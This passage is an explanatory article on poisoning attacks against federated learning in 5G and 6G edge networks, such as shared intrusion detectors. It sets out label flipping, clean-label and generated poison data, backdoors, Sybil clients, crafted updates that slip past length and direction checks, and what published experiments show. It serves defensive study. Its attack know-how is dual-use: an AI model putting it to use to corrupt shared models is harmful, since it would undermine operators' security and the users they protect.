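# Poisoning attacks on edge AI in 6G networks, and how far the defences hold

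## How does a mobile network train a model on its devices' data?

Federated learning trains one shared AI model across many devices, which keep their data and send only changes to the model. Designers of sixth-generation (6G) mobile networks, the planned successors of today's 5G, want to use it widely because the data their models need is produced on phones, sensors, vehicles and base stations. But a compromised device takes part in the training like any other, and can spoil the model for everyone who uses it. In this attack, called poisoning, the attacker corrupts either the data the device trains on or the change it sends.

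Suppose an operator wants to train an intrusion detector, a model that recognises attacks on its network, such as a storm of connection requests from thousands of hijacked sensors. The base stations and the equipment around them can directly measure how many devices try to connect each minute, how many succeed, and where calls and text messages suddenly surge. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hussain, Bilal and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 studies, puts the delay of sending such traffic to a detector in the cloud at 80 to 120 milliseconds. Connected vehicles and remote surgery allow only 1 to 10 milliseconds for the whole exchange, so the detector has to run close to the radio.

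That settles where the detector runs, but the operator could still train it in one data centre and send out copies. The case for training at the edge of the network depends more on how much data there is and who owns it. Perin, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks*, argue that constantly sending raw data to one collector would use too much bandwidth and energy. They add that operators, equipment makers and business customers each have their own privacy rules and commercial secrets, so it is often unrealistic for one party to own all the data. Federated learning lets these organisations build a detector together without pooling their records.

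### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. The participants are the clients (here the base stations, and those sensors that have enough computing power) and an edge server, a computer at or near a base station that combines their work. A round goes like this:

1. The edge server chooses the clients and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters.
2. Each client tries the model on a small batch of its own records. It calculates which way each parameter would have to move to reduce the errors, and moves all of them a small step in that direction. It repeats this with further batches.
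3. The client subtracts the model it received from the model it now has. The difference is its update. For a detector with a million parameters, the update is a list of a million numbers.
4. The client sends the update to the edge server. The traffic records stay where they are.
5. The edge server combines the updates, adds the result to the model and begins the next round.

The standard rule for step 5 is FedAvg, short for federated averaging. It gives each update a weight in proportion to the amount of data behind it:

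new model = old model + (n₁/n)·Δ₁ + (n₂/n)·Δ₂ + … + (n_K/n)·Δ_K

Here K is the number of clients, Δ₁ is the update from client 1, n₁ is the number of records client 1 trained on, and n is the total number of records across all clients. Suppose three base stations hold 600, 300 and 100 records, and their updates for one parameter are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.4. FedAvg then moves that parameter by 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.11.

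The record counts come from the clients, and the server cannot check them without seeing the data. If the smallest station claimed 9,000 records instead of 100, its share of the average would rise from 10% to about 91%. An operator can prevent this by capping the weights or making them equal, but the average then ignores real differences in how much data each client has. The server described here sees every update, but some designs hide individual updates from it, either with cryptography that reveals only their sum (secure aggregation) or by letting the radio signals add up in the air (over-the-air computation).

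### Why one bad update can ruin the average

Equal weights do not make the average safe. Take five clients and look at a single parameter. Four honest clients send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2, which average to 1.05. The fifth sends −20. The edge server calculates

(1.0 + 1.1 + 0.9 + 1.2 − 20) / 5 = −15.8 / 5 = −3.16

and moves the parameter the wrong way, three times as far as the honest clients would have moved it the right way.

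The attacker can also choose the value of the average. If K clients have equal weight and the honest ones average m, an attacker who wants an overall average of a must send K·a − (K − 1)·m. With five clients, an honest average of 1.05 and a target of −3.16, that is −15.8 − 4.2 = −20. With a thousand clients, it is about −4,209. Adding honest clients therefore does not protect a plain average, because the attacker only has to send a larger number, and FedAvg does not limit its size. The attacker needs an estimate of m, but it can see which way the model has been moving because every client receives the new model each round.

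The −20 is the obvious value to discard from those five. Choosing which real updates to discard is much harder, because honest clients' updates also differ from one another.

Statisticians call data independent and identically distributed (IID) when every record comes from the same distribution and no record influences another. If someone shuffled a city's traffic records and dealt them to four base stations, each station would get roughly the same mix and send similar updates. Real base stations hold non-IID data. Thousands of phones connect to a station beside a stadium within minutes on match nights, while the same machines report to a station beside a factory every few seconds, day and night.

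Suppose three stations send 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 for some parameter, and the stadium sends −2.5. The stadium's update is genuine, and it contains the only evidence that a sudden crowd isn't necessarily an attack. If the server discards it, the detector will raise the alarm at every match. But if the server keeps it, the average falls to 0.125, the parameter hardly moves, and the model suits neither kind of place. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Resilient Federated Learning in CyberEdge Networks* that such differences slow training and worsen its result, and that FedAvg often handles them badly. One remedy in their survey is to group similar clients, average within each group, and then combine the groups.

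The method is designed so that the edge server cannot see the data, which leaves the server no direct way to distinguish a dishonest client from an honest one in an unusual place. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, call this difficulty inherent. It affects nearly every defence that judges a client by how much it differs from the others.

To compare whole updates, a server can treat each one as an arrow (a vector) and measure its length and its direction. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the update (3, 4) has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two updates: multiply them entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by both lengths. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Measured against an honest update of (3, 4), some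 other updates look like this:

| Update | Length | Cosine similarity with (3, 4) | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 5 | 0.96 | Nearly the same change |
| (30, 40) | 50 | 1 | The same change, ten times too strong |
| (4, −3) | 5 | 0 | A change unrelated to the honest one |
| (−3, −4) | 5 | −1 | Cancels the honest change |

A check on length alone would accept (−3, −4), and a check on direction alone would accept (30, 40). Even both checks together can miss a small, targeted change. If an attacker copies an honest update of length 5 and adds 0.5 to one parameter that the honest clients don't change, the length rises to 5.02 and the cosine similarity with the original is still 0.995.

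### Where 5G and 6G networks would use it

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), the alliance of standards bodies that writes the technical specifications for mobile networks, has already put federated learning into 5G. *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (2025) distinguishes between 3GPP's work on using AI to run the network better and its work on carrying and supporting the AI of third-party applications.

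Phones take part mainly through applications. A keyboard that learns to predict the next word is an early example of federated learning. In slides on 3GPP's work, Jain (2024) showed the general arrangement, in which user devices hold local models and data, and an application's server holds the global model. 3GPP's main architecture specification, *23.501v20.2.0*, lists functions of the 5G core network that assist such training, and an application can subscribe to network events for that purpose. But the application's owner decides who may take part and how to combine the updates, so the network operator's own defences may never apply to those updates.

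Edge servers are the natural place for the network's own detectors. In the design that Hussain and colleagues assembled from the literature, a detector at each edge site learns from local traffic, and a server in the operator's core combines the updates. Each edge site therefore acts as a client. Devices can also be clients of an edge server, which averages their updates and sends a single update to the core.

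The radio access network (the base stations and the equipment that controls them) could also train models this way. In the open variant known as O-RAN, software controllers manage the radio equipment and run add-on applications from different suppliers. Several controllers could train a shared model for tasks such as recognising jamming or allocating radio capacity. Perin and colleagues mention a similar use, in which models identify a transmitter by small peculiarities of its signal.

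The most detailed specifications cover the core network's Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF), which collects data from the rest of the network and produces statistics and predictions. 3GPP divides the NWDAF into a part that trains models and a part that applies them. Release 18 of the specifications added federated learning across several NWDAFs, according to NTT Docomo's *Special Articles on 3GPP Release 18 Standardization Activities (2)*. 3GPP's *6.2C Federated Learning among Multiple NWDAFs* describes the procedure. An NWDAF that needs a model requests one, and NWDAFs in different areas then train it together, exchanging models and learning results instead of input data.

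This is horizontal federated learning, in which the clients hold the same kind of records about different users or places. 3GPP's current architecture specification also provides for vertical federated learning, in which the clients hold different facts about the same users. For example, an operator might have data on a customer's movements, while a video service has data on what the same customer watches.

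Some of these settings are much more exposed than others. A federation of NWDAFs has a handful of clients, all on an operator's premises, while a federation of phones may have millions, owned by strangers. But even an NWDAF learns from what devices do on the network, so someone who controls enough phones can influence its training data without becoming a client.

### What the standards have settled by late 2026

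No 6G specification for any of this exists yet. The radio branch of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU-R) sets the overall framework for 6G, which it calls IMT-2030, and approves the radio standards. 3GPP writes the detailed specifications. IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* (2026) notes that these have no legal standing until regional standards bodies adopt them. IEEE ComSoc also expects 3GPP alone to specify the core network, as it did for 5G. If so, 3GPP, not the ITU, will set the rules for federated learning among NWDAFs.

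3GPP publishes its work in numbered releases. The 6G part of Release 20 consists only of studies, according to Jain and Chen's slides, *3GPP Release 20* (2026). Release 21 will contain the first 6G specifications. In Singapore in June 2026, 3GPP approved its first study of 6G radio, which covers deployment scenarios and requirements. TelecomTV's *First 6G RAN study approved* (2026) describes the study as aligned with the ITU-R framework and ready to be submitted to the ITU as a contribution.

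The same meeting set the timetable for Release 21. Qualcomm (2026) expects 3GPP to approve the scope of the 6G radio work in March 2027, then freeze the physical-layer functions in September 2028 and the protocol functions in December 2028. IEEE ComSoc gives June 2028 for the system architecture, including the role of AI in the core, and March 2029 for the final code freeze. The architecture group's study has 24 key issues to settle before then, according to GSMA's *6G Progress Report* (2026).

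Tomás (2026), in *AI architecture remains unsettled as 6G core timeline compresses*, reported on 20 October that 3GPP was still considering whether 6G should build AI into the existing network functions, give it a separate domain or move to a design based on software agents. According to Muñoz (2026), in *El 6G se atasca por la falta de acuerdo*, 3GPP also failed to agree on the path from 5G to 6G and postponed the decision to a December meeting in Boston, though this has not so far changed the expected commercial launch around 2030.

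The question about AI matters more for poisoning, because the answer will determine which machines train the model, which machine combines the updates and who supplies the software for both. Until 3GPP decides, researchers studying poisoning in 6G have to assume an architecture, and results that depend on what information the server can access may not apply to the network operators eventually build.

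### How an attacker gets in

The most obvious way in is through a physically exposed device. Sensors in factories, streets and remote installations lack the physical security of a data centre. Sen and Dasgupta describe how someone with physical access can extract cryptographic keys, install malicious firmware, or disturb the device's surroundings until it malfunctions. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2026) sorts attackers by the access they have. Some can only choose what a device senses and watch how it responds. Others control its software, can handle the device itself, or can open up its chips in a laboratory. These profiles mainly concern attacks on finished models, but they fit training as well. Even the weakest attacker can feed a client misleading data by staging what its sensor records.

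Malware on a phone gives an attacker control of its software without physical contact. The attacker can then alter the records the phone trains on, or replace its update with another list of numbers. Malware also scales better than stealing sensors one by one, because the same malicious app can run on many phones.

An attacker may also create fake clients instead of breaking into real ones, which is called a Sybil attack. The cost depends on who runs the training. A thousand fake clients require a thousand subscriptions if each client needs its own mobile subscription, but they cost almost nothing if an application accepts anyone with an email address. A base station can also help detect fakes, because it can estimate the direction a signal comes from. A hundred supposedly separate devices that all transmit from one spot are suspicious.

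An attacker gains the most by compromising a supplier. Sen and Dasgupta warn that a hijacked update server can spread malicious code to many devices at once. In O-RAN, the add-on applications come from many companies, and Hussain and colleagues note that operators also rent out slices of the network to businesses whose security they cannot audit.

In 2021, poor security at the camera company Verkada let intruders into 150,000 live cameras that used AI to analyse their footage, as Oesch and colleagues recount. This was a breach of privacy, and the cameras were running models rather than training one together. Had they been clients in federated learning, one supplier's weak security could have exposed all of them to an attacker. Many defences work only while honest clients are in the majority, so it matters a great deal whether an attacker captures one sensor or a whole product line.

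### Why authentication is not enough

Mobile networks are good at keeping impostors out. Barua, Khan and colleagues explain in *Beyond Fragmented Standards* that a 5G device and its home operator share a long-term secret key, which the device keeps on its SIM. Each side proves to the other that it has the key, and both derive further keys from it to protect their messages. A stranger's laptop posing as one of the operator's sensors doesn't have the key, so it fails at the first step.

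Malware on a genuine phone does not face this obstacle and does not need to steal the key. It changes the data or the update in the phone's memory, and the phone then encrypts and sends the result. The network receives an intact message from a legitimate subscriber, encrypted with the correct key. Authentication identifies the sender and encryption protects the update in transit, but neither shows how the device produced it.

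The same limit applies to permission to join a federation. A draft security study by 3GPP (2024) covers authorising members in vertical federated learning and protecting the data they exchange. Both measures keep outsiders away, but neither stops an authorised member from sending poisoned data.

Remote attestation goes further by requiring special hardware in each device to prove cryptographically, before the device takes part, that it is running approved software. This check would expose an altered operating system and stop a good deal of ordinary malware, so an operator that can require it probably should. But Sen and Dasgupta note that many of the smallest devices lack the full hardware support, and that attestation is complicated to run across so many kinds of equipment. Oesch and colleagues add that approved software may itself be malicious, as happens when an attacker compromises the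 supplier. Attestation also doesn't prevent someone from manipulating what a sensor records, even if the sensor's software is flawless.

An operator therefore also has to examine the updates or limit the effect of any one update. The European Union is funding research on 6G security, some of it on this problem. Computer Weekly's *European Union unveils €8m 6G smart networks security project* (2026) reported in June on a project with 19 industry and academic partners that is meant to shape the architecture of European 6G networks.

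In *ROBUST-6G*, Siniarski, Sandeepa and colleagues set out the plan for an earlier EU project of the same name. They identify poisoning as a threat to edge AI and propose four countermeasures: clustering the updates, aggregation rules, reference datasets and differential privacy, "although these methods have limitations". The project also aims to add explainable AI to trace a suspicious result back to the training examples that influenced it most, without exposing private data.

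ROBUST-6G also plans to train intrusion detectors without a central server. Perin and colleagues, whose work the project funded, describe a possible design in which each node exchanges models with its neighbours and gives less weight to neighbours that look unreliable, for example because their models deviate or their explanations do not fit what the node has observed. This removes the single server that an attacker could capture to take over the whole model. However, each node then has to judge its neighbours' updates itself, usually with fewer to compare than a central server would have.

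## What can an attacker poison, and how much harm does poisoned data do?

In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the records on a client, which then trains on them by the normal procedure and sends the resulting update. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update itself before the client sends it. Both attacks happen during training, whereas in evasion the attacker manipulates the inputs of a model after its training, as *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026) explains in a survey of O-RAN data. Perin and colleagues list misallocated radio resources, poorer service and even large-scale disruption among the possible results of a corrupted model in a 6G network.

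Researchers sort these attacks in different ways. Ferrag, Friha and colleagues (2023), in *Edge Learning for 6G-enabled Internet of Things*, list eight classes of attack on machine learning, with poisoning, backdoor, Sybil and Byzantine attacks as separate entries. But these four overlap. Someone who sets up a hundred fake clients and gives them mislabelled data in order to plant a backdoor fits at least three of them. It is clearer to ask four separate questions about any attack:

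| Question | Possible answers | Example with an intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker change? | The data or the update | Relabels recorded port scans as normal traffic, or rewrites the client's list of numbers |
| What is the aim? | Untargeted: lower accuracy in general | The detector makes so many mistakes that the operator switches it off |
| | Targeted: chosen errors, with normal behaviour otherwise | The detector misses port scans but catches everything else |
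| | Backdoor: chosen errors only when a trigger is present | The detector misses any attack whose packets carry a certain pattern |
| What does the attacker know? | Anything from the model's outputs alone to the whole system | Sees only alarms, or knows the model and the server's aggregation rule |
| Do the attackers coordinate? | One client, several that collude, or one attacker with many fake clients | A hundred infected sensors make the same small change |

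How visible an attack is depends largely on the attacker's aim. An operator that tests the model on ordinary traffic will notice an untargeted attack because accuracy falls. A backdoor barely changes accuracy until someone uses the trigger, which is why Wan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning*, regard backdoors as particularly insidious. They also judge that backdoors planted through data are weaker and easier to remove than those planted through model updates.

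Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, use three common levels to describe an attacker's knowledge. A black-box attacker can only query the model and see its outputs. A grey-box attacker knows part of the model or its parameters, and a white-box attacker knows all of it, including the training settings. The black-box case is unusual in federated learning because every client receives the current model. A compromised client normally lacks the other clients' data and updates. Wan and colleagues warn that it may overhear those updates because radio is a broadcast medium. A mobile network's encryption should prevent this unless the attacker also has the keys.

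Much of the theory assumes a worst-case attacker, called a Byzantine client. Such a client can send anything, and the usual definition also lets Byzantine clients collude and see everything that passes between the honest clients and the server. A defence that withstands them also withstands weaker attackers. However, an attack that succeeds only for an all-knowing attacker may not be possible in a real network.

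### The forms of data poisoning

The simplest form of data poisoning is label flipping. In the targeted version that *GShield* (2025) describes, the attacker relabels every record of one class, such as port scans, as another, such as normal traffic, and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. An untargeted attacker can instead shuffle labels at random. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a refinement in which the attacker measures which classes already look most alike to the model and swaps their labels, because those classes are the easiest to confuse.

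Label flipping doesn't make the records themselves look strange, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out, but anyone who compares a record with its label can see the mistake. An analyst could check a sample by hand in a central data centre, but not in federated learning, where the records stay on the client.

In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct. This suits an attacker who cannot alter the labels, for example because someone else certifies them. The attacker instead makes small changes to the records. Suppose it wants the detector to accept a particular scan, t. It starts from a genuine normal record, b, and looks for a poisoned record x that makes the following sum small:

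‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β·‖x − b‖²

Here φ(x) is the model's internal representation of x, the numbers its last layer uses to classify x. The first term brings x close to the scan in that representation. The second keeps x itself close to the normal record, and β balances the two terms. When the client trains on x with its correct label, "normal", the model also learns to classify the region around the scan as normal. Raj P V and colleagues consider such attacks hard to notice, but infeasible when the clients' data is non-IID.

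An attacker can also generate records from scratch. Raj P V and colleagues describe attacks that use a generative adversarial network, a pair of models in which one produces fake records and the other tries to distinguish them from real ones. The attacker trains the pair to imitate other clients' data without ever seeing that data, then uses the imitations as poison. *PCDM* (2026) does this with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic records. Its attacker controls some wireless clients but can change only their local datasets, not how they train. Generated records help an attacker whose captured sensor holds little data, and they also increase the sensor's weight under FedAvg.

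The last form needs no access to the client's software. The attacker feeds a false signal to a sensor that is working correctly. In O-RAN, the controllers learn from measurements that phones report, such as signal quality. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* describes how a botnet of compromised phones could report false values and so poison the models in those controllers. The phones are not clients in the training, and the controller that learns from them may itself be uncompromised. For some tasks, false measurements also corrupt the labels, as in traffic forecasting, where the model uses the load measured an hour later as the correct answer.

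### Can poisoned data do everything a poisoned update can?

Model poisoning can do anything that data poisoning can, because an attacker can train on any poisoned dataset it prepares and send the resulting update directly. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls this step trivial, and adds that data poisoning is easier to carry out and harder to detect.

The converse is much less obvious. A poisoned update can be any list of numbers, and many lists may not correspond to training on any possible records. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that the converse nevertheless holds under certain conditions. They studied personalised federated learning, in which each client keeps its own local model and a penalty pulls that model towards the shared one. The stronger the penalty, the closer this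 comes to ordinary federated learning. The theorem requires that:

- each client's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, without separate valleys where training could get stuck;
- a client that supplies enough honest data will very probably obtain a local model as close as it likes to the one it wants, a property they call local PAC* learning;
- the penalty is one of three standard functions of the distance between the local and the shared model;
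- the server's step size stays constant; and
- the malicious updates converge, so that the attacker ends up sending nearly the same update every round.

Under these conditions, an attacker can steer the shared model to a chosen target with malicious updates if and only if some poisoned dataset brings the model as close as desired to that target. The proof shows how to build the dataset. Because the malicious updates converge, there is one fixed local model that would produce almost the same final update. The attacker generates random inputs, labels them with that fixed model and gives them to its client. With enough of these records, the client recovers the fixed model through honest training, and its updates pull the shared model to the target.

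The poisoned records may look odd, however. In linear regression, a single record is enough, but its input has to grow in proportion to the number of clients and its label with the square of that number. With a thousand clients, a basic outlier check would find such a record. The attacker can instead use records of ordinary size, but the number of records needed then grows with the square of the number of clients.

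The result also means that known limits on defences apply to data poisoning. If F of N clients are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee to keep the shared model closer to the honest clients' average than F/(N − F) times the largest disagreement between any two honest clients. With three malicious clients in ten, that is 3/7, or about 43%, of the disagreement. This matters little if the honest clients would train nearly the same model, but a great deal if their data is strongly non-IID. Once half the clients are malicious, no algorithm can offer any such guarantee.

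The theorem generally doesn't cover deep neural networks. Their loss isn't convex, and swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the parameters but not the function the network computes, so there is no single preferred set of parameters to recover from the data. Farhadkhani and colleagues apply their result only to the last layer of such a network, with the earlier layers fixed.

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned images could harm whole neural networks as much as malicious updates do. They computed a malicious update, then searched for images that would produce a similar one in training. An exact match is often impossible because each image has only 3,072 numbers to adjust, far fewer than the model has parameters. Even so, when poisoned images made up 1% of each batch and the learner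 used plain averaging, training broke down completely in three of four runs. The same attack only slowed learning with Adam, a common training method that rescales each step. Malicious updates sent directly reduced accuracy to about 10% with both methods, which is the level of guessing among ten classes. The attacker had unusual advantages, since it knew the model's parameters and prepared new images for every step.

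Theory now supports the view that data poisoning is weaker than a Byzantine attack. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that the 2022 equivalence covers only training without a robust aggregation rule. They analysed a rule that averages the most consistent group of updates, and studied how sensitive the final model is to a change in one honest record. A more sensitive model may do worse on new data. With f malicious clients among n, data poisoning adds sensitivity proportional to f/(n − f). Once a third or more of the clients are malicious, a Byzantine attack adds sensitivity at least proportional to √(f/(n − 2f)). For 15 clients, ignoring constants, the formulas give 0.5 for data poisoning and 1 for a Byzantine attack with five malicious clients, and about 0.9 and 2.6 with seven. The gap arises because a Byzantine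 client can watch the training and react, while a data poisoner has to commit to a dataset before training begins.

Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a client prove that it computed its update correctly from a dataset it had committed to earlier, without revealing the data. An attacker could then no longer submit made-up updates but could still poison the data, because the proofs would not show whether the data was true.

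### When do wrong labels win?

Wan and colleagues knew of no widely reported backdoor attack on wireless federated learning by the end of 2023, so the evidence on harm comes from experiments. The experimental results vary greatly, and a simple calculation explains much of the variation.

Suppose a detector gives each record a probability p of being an attack, and ten clients hold equal numbers of nearly identical port scans. For each record, training moves the model in proportion to y − p, where y is 1 if the label is "attack" and 0 if it is "normal". When p is 0.9, a flipped label lowers it with a strength of 0.9, nine times the strength with which an honest label raises it. The effect of a flipped label weakens as p falls, and the two effects balance when p equals the share of scans labelled "attack". If three of the ten clients flip all their labels, p settles at 0.7 and the detector still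 reports the scans, but if seven do, p settles at 0.3 and the detector misses them.

*Federated Art Chase* (2026) found this pattern in images. The attack relabelled pictures of circles as donuts and had little effect under FedAvg unless it relabelled most of the 1,381 circles in the training data. The effect depended on the share of circles with the wrong label, not the share of malicious clients. The experiment kept most of the network fixed during training, which is close to the simple case above.

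Honest clients can't outvote a backdoor, because none of their records carry the trigger and so nothing in their data contradicts the attacker's labels. The same can happen with a rare class of traffic that only one or two clients see, which is a common situation with non-IID data. In the stadium example, an attacker who controls the one station beside the stadium supplies nearly all the data about sudden crowds.

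The calculation also assumes that the attacker fixes the labels in advance. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) lets the attacker choose again in every round. The attacker uses the current model to score each record by how far a false label would turn the combined update away from the honest direction, then flips the labels with the highest scores. This did substantially more damage than random flipping, and flipping just 5% of the labels was enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable. For the same number of flips, an attacker did more harm by choosing from many records than by flipping most of the labels in a small set. For example, an attacker who can access 40% of the data and flips a quarter of those labels tends to do more harm than one who can access 10% and flips them all.

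These experiments used IID images, and the attacker could see the model and the honest clients' gradients in every round. A compromised client receives the model but would have to estimate those gradients from its own data. These results are therefore closer to an upper limit on what a capable attacker could do, which random flipping by a minority probably understates.

### The experiment on 6G intrusion detection

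In *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Edge Learning for Digital Twin 6G-enabled IoTs*, Ferrag, Kantarci and colleagues (2023) tested data poisoning on the kind of detector a 6G operator might train. They used Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of more than 20 million records of normal and malicious traffic, with over 63 features. The data came from a purpose-built test network with seven layers, from sensors to the cloud. The detector, a convolutional neural network, had to classify each record as normal traffic or one of 14 kinds of attack, including floods, scans and ransomware.

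Ten clients trained the model for ten rounds, with zero, three or seven of them malicious in separate runs. The malicious clients labelled part of their normal traffic as attacks (60% of it in the runs with class-by-class results). The server combined the updates with a plain weighted average and had no defence. In the paper's headline result, seven malicious clients reduced the detector's accuracy from 94.93% to 85.98% on IID data and from 94.18% to 30.04% on non-IID data.

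These figures suggest that non-IID data makes poisoning far more harmful. But they come from the tenth round alone, and the full series looks very different:

| Round | 3 malicious, IID | 3 malicious, non-IID | 7 malicious, IID | 7 malicious, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.86% | 84.77% | 4.99% | 86.64% |
| 2 | 89.04% | 93.18% | 5.00% | 13.13% |
| 3 | 89.52% | 72.66% | 15.94% | 91.31% |
| 4 | 92.48% | 93.94% | 86.47% | 12.04% |
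| 5 | 17.09% | 93.52% | 6.73% | 92.63% |
| 6 | 94.41% | 94.11% | 86.14% | 17.20% |
| 7 | 80.87% | 93.34% | 5.14% | 93.53% |
| 8 | 92.79% | 94.04% | 85.85% | 75.73% |
| 9 | 20.91% | 93.70% | 7.55% | 93.99% |
| 10 | 94.33% | 94.00% | 85.98% | 30.04% |

With seven malicious clients, accuracy jumps up and down almost every round. If the experiment had stopped after round 9, the published result would have been a fall in accuracy to 7.55% with IID data and only a slight fall, to 93.99%, with non-IID data. Average accuracy over all ten rounds was also higher with non-IID data (about 61%) than with IID data (about 39%), the reverse of the published result. The experiment therefore doesn't show that non-IID data makes data poisoning worse, although there are good theoretical reasons to expect it.

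It does show that poisoned data can make training very unstable. With only three malicious clients, IID accuracy fell to 17.09% in round 5 and 20.91% in round 9, though the last round was within a percentage point of the clean result. An operator that deployed each round's model immediately would be exposed to those drops, but could avoid them by using a trustworthy test set to keep the best model so far. In the non-IID run with seven malicious clients, that model was almost as accurate as the clean one.

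The comparison with seven malicious clients is also weak evidence about defences, because seven in ten is a majority and most defences assume that the majority is honest. Ferrag and colleagues found the attack severe only when the attacker controlled more than 51% of the clients. The comparison doesn't test data poisoning alone either, because the attack they describe also uses floods of traffic to force honest clients out of the training.

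Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the harm. When Ferrag and colleagues trained a similar detector centrally, on data in which 60% of the normal traffic carried a false label, it no longer recognised any normal traffic and its accuracy fell from 93.01% to 21.76%. Results for most other classes changed little, which suggests that normal traffic makes up about 70% of the test records. A detector can therefore score well by recognising normal traffic and little else. In the federated IID test with seven malicious clients, overall accuracy fell by nine percentage points, and the detector still recognised all the normal traffic. But the share of ICMP floods (a common way to overwhelm a machine with requests) that it identified correctly fell from 100% to 0%, and the share for traffic from backdoor malware fell from 95% to 1%.

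The detector still recognised normal traffic, which fits the voting calculation. If the clients held equal amounts of data, seven clients that mislabelled 60% of their normal traffic would mislabel 42% of all normal traffic, which is less than half. The calculation does not account for the collapse on floods and malware, and the paper does not explain it. When the detector only had to separate attacks from normal traffic, it ended at 100% accuracy even with seven malicious clients.

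### Newer tests on network tasks

Later experiments mostly confirm that a minority of clients with wrong labels has trouble corrupting a shared intrusion detector. In *BRFID* (2026), three clients trained detectors on CICIDS2017, a public dataset of network traffic, and one of them flipped up to 60% of its labels. The shared detector's accuracy changed by at most 0.02 percentage points. The attacker mainly damaged its own model, whose accuracy fell from 99.96% to 97.65% with 40% of the labels flipped, and to 84.33% with 60%. As in the earlier experiments, accuracy dropped sharply only after more than half the labels were false.

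Much of this resilience comes from the detector's design. Each client contributed 100 decision trees, and the shared detector took the majority vote of all 300, so one client could never cast more than a third of the votes. The result does not carry over to FedAvg, which takes a plain average of neural network updates and sets no such limit on a client's influence.

For someone attacking a vehicle network, hiding an attack is a more natural aim than causing false alarms. In *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025), the attacker relabelled malicious signals as benign so that the network would miss a later attack. The detectors missed more threats as the attacker flipped more labels and reached more vehicles, but they still recognised benign signals well, so tests on benign signals alone would not have revealed the problem.

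Losada and colleagues present their work as a study of O-RAN, but the data they poisoned was CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. They varied the poisoned share from 5% to 40% and stopped there because results deteriorate rapidly as the share approaches half. Their results are useful evidence about poisoning in general, but an operator can't use them to predict what would happen to a radio controller.

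Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks*, simulated a real telecoms task with non-IID data. Small base stations jointly learned when to sleep to save energy, while a large base station stayed on and combined their models. Each small station looked at recent traffic and chose to stay active, sleep or sleep deeply. Its reward rose with the data it delivered and fell with lost packets and energy use. An attacker who corrupts the recorded rewards can teach a station to sleep when its users need it, even though the task has no labels to flip.

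Zhang and colleagues compared a data poisoning baseline with two attacks that craft the model parameters directly. The crafted attacks reduced the network's performance by 34% and 77%, and both did more harm than the poisoned data. They could also adapt to the server's aggregation rule during training, which an attacker cannot do with a dataset prepared in advance.

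## How do poisoned model updates avoid standing out?

An attacker who rewrites a client's update can send any list of numbers, but the edge server can compare that list with the other clients' updates and discard it if it looks wrong. The crudest attacks make no attempt to avoid this. In later attacks, the attacker searches for the most harmful update that still looks like one from an honest client.

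### Why crude attacks are easy to catch

In sign-flipping, a client trains honestly but multiplies its update by −1 before sending it. The flipped update passes a check on length, but the attack does little harm. If 20 of 100 equally weighted clients flip their signs and honest clients send m on average, the overall average is 0.8m − 0.2m = 0.6m, so training slows but still moves in the right direction. To reverse it, each of the 20 clients has to send more than 4m in the wrong direction. If the honest updates are all close to m, the malicious ones are then more than four times as long, and a simple limit on length catches them.

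Model replacement needs even longer updates. The attacker trains a backdoored model, X, and tries to get the server to adopt it in a single round. Near the end of training, the honest updates roughly cancel out, so the attacker can ignore them and send K·(X − G), where G is the current shared model and K is the number of clients. The server divides this by K and arrives at X. With 100 clients, moving the model by a length of 5 takes an update of length 500. If the server caps every update at length 5, the attacker moves the model by only 0.05 per round, or 1% of the distance to X.

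*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* credits Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2018) with an attack that replaces the model near the end of training. The paper's own attack causes attacker-chosen errors while the model is still far from fully trained, and it worked even against aggregation rules designed to withstand Byzantine clients.

### Why a million parameters help the attacker

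Honest updates to a large model differ widely, even when the clients hold similar data, which makes a malicious update harder to spot.

Suppose a model has a million parameters, and the honest values for each one follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, independently of the other parameters. A typical honest update is then

√(1,000,000 × 0.5²) = 500

away from the mean. Nearly every honest update lies between 499 and 501 from the mean, and none lies close to it.

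Now an attacker takes the mean and shifts every parameter by 0.5, up or down, whichever does more harm. This update is also 500 from the mean. No single parameter looks odd, because about a third of honest clients are at least 0.5 from the mean on any given parameter. Comparing updates in pairs doesn't help either, because the malicious update is about 707 from any honest one, the same distance as between two honest updates.

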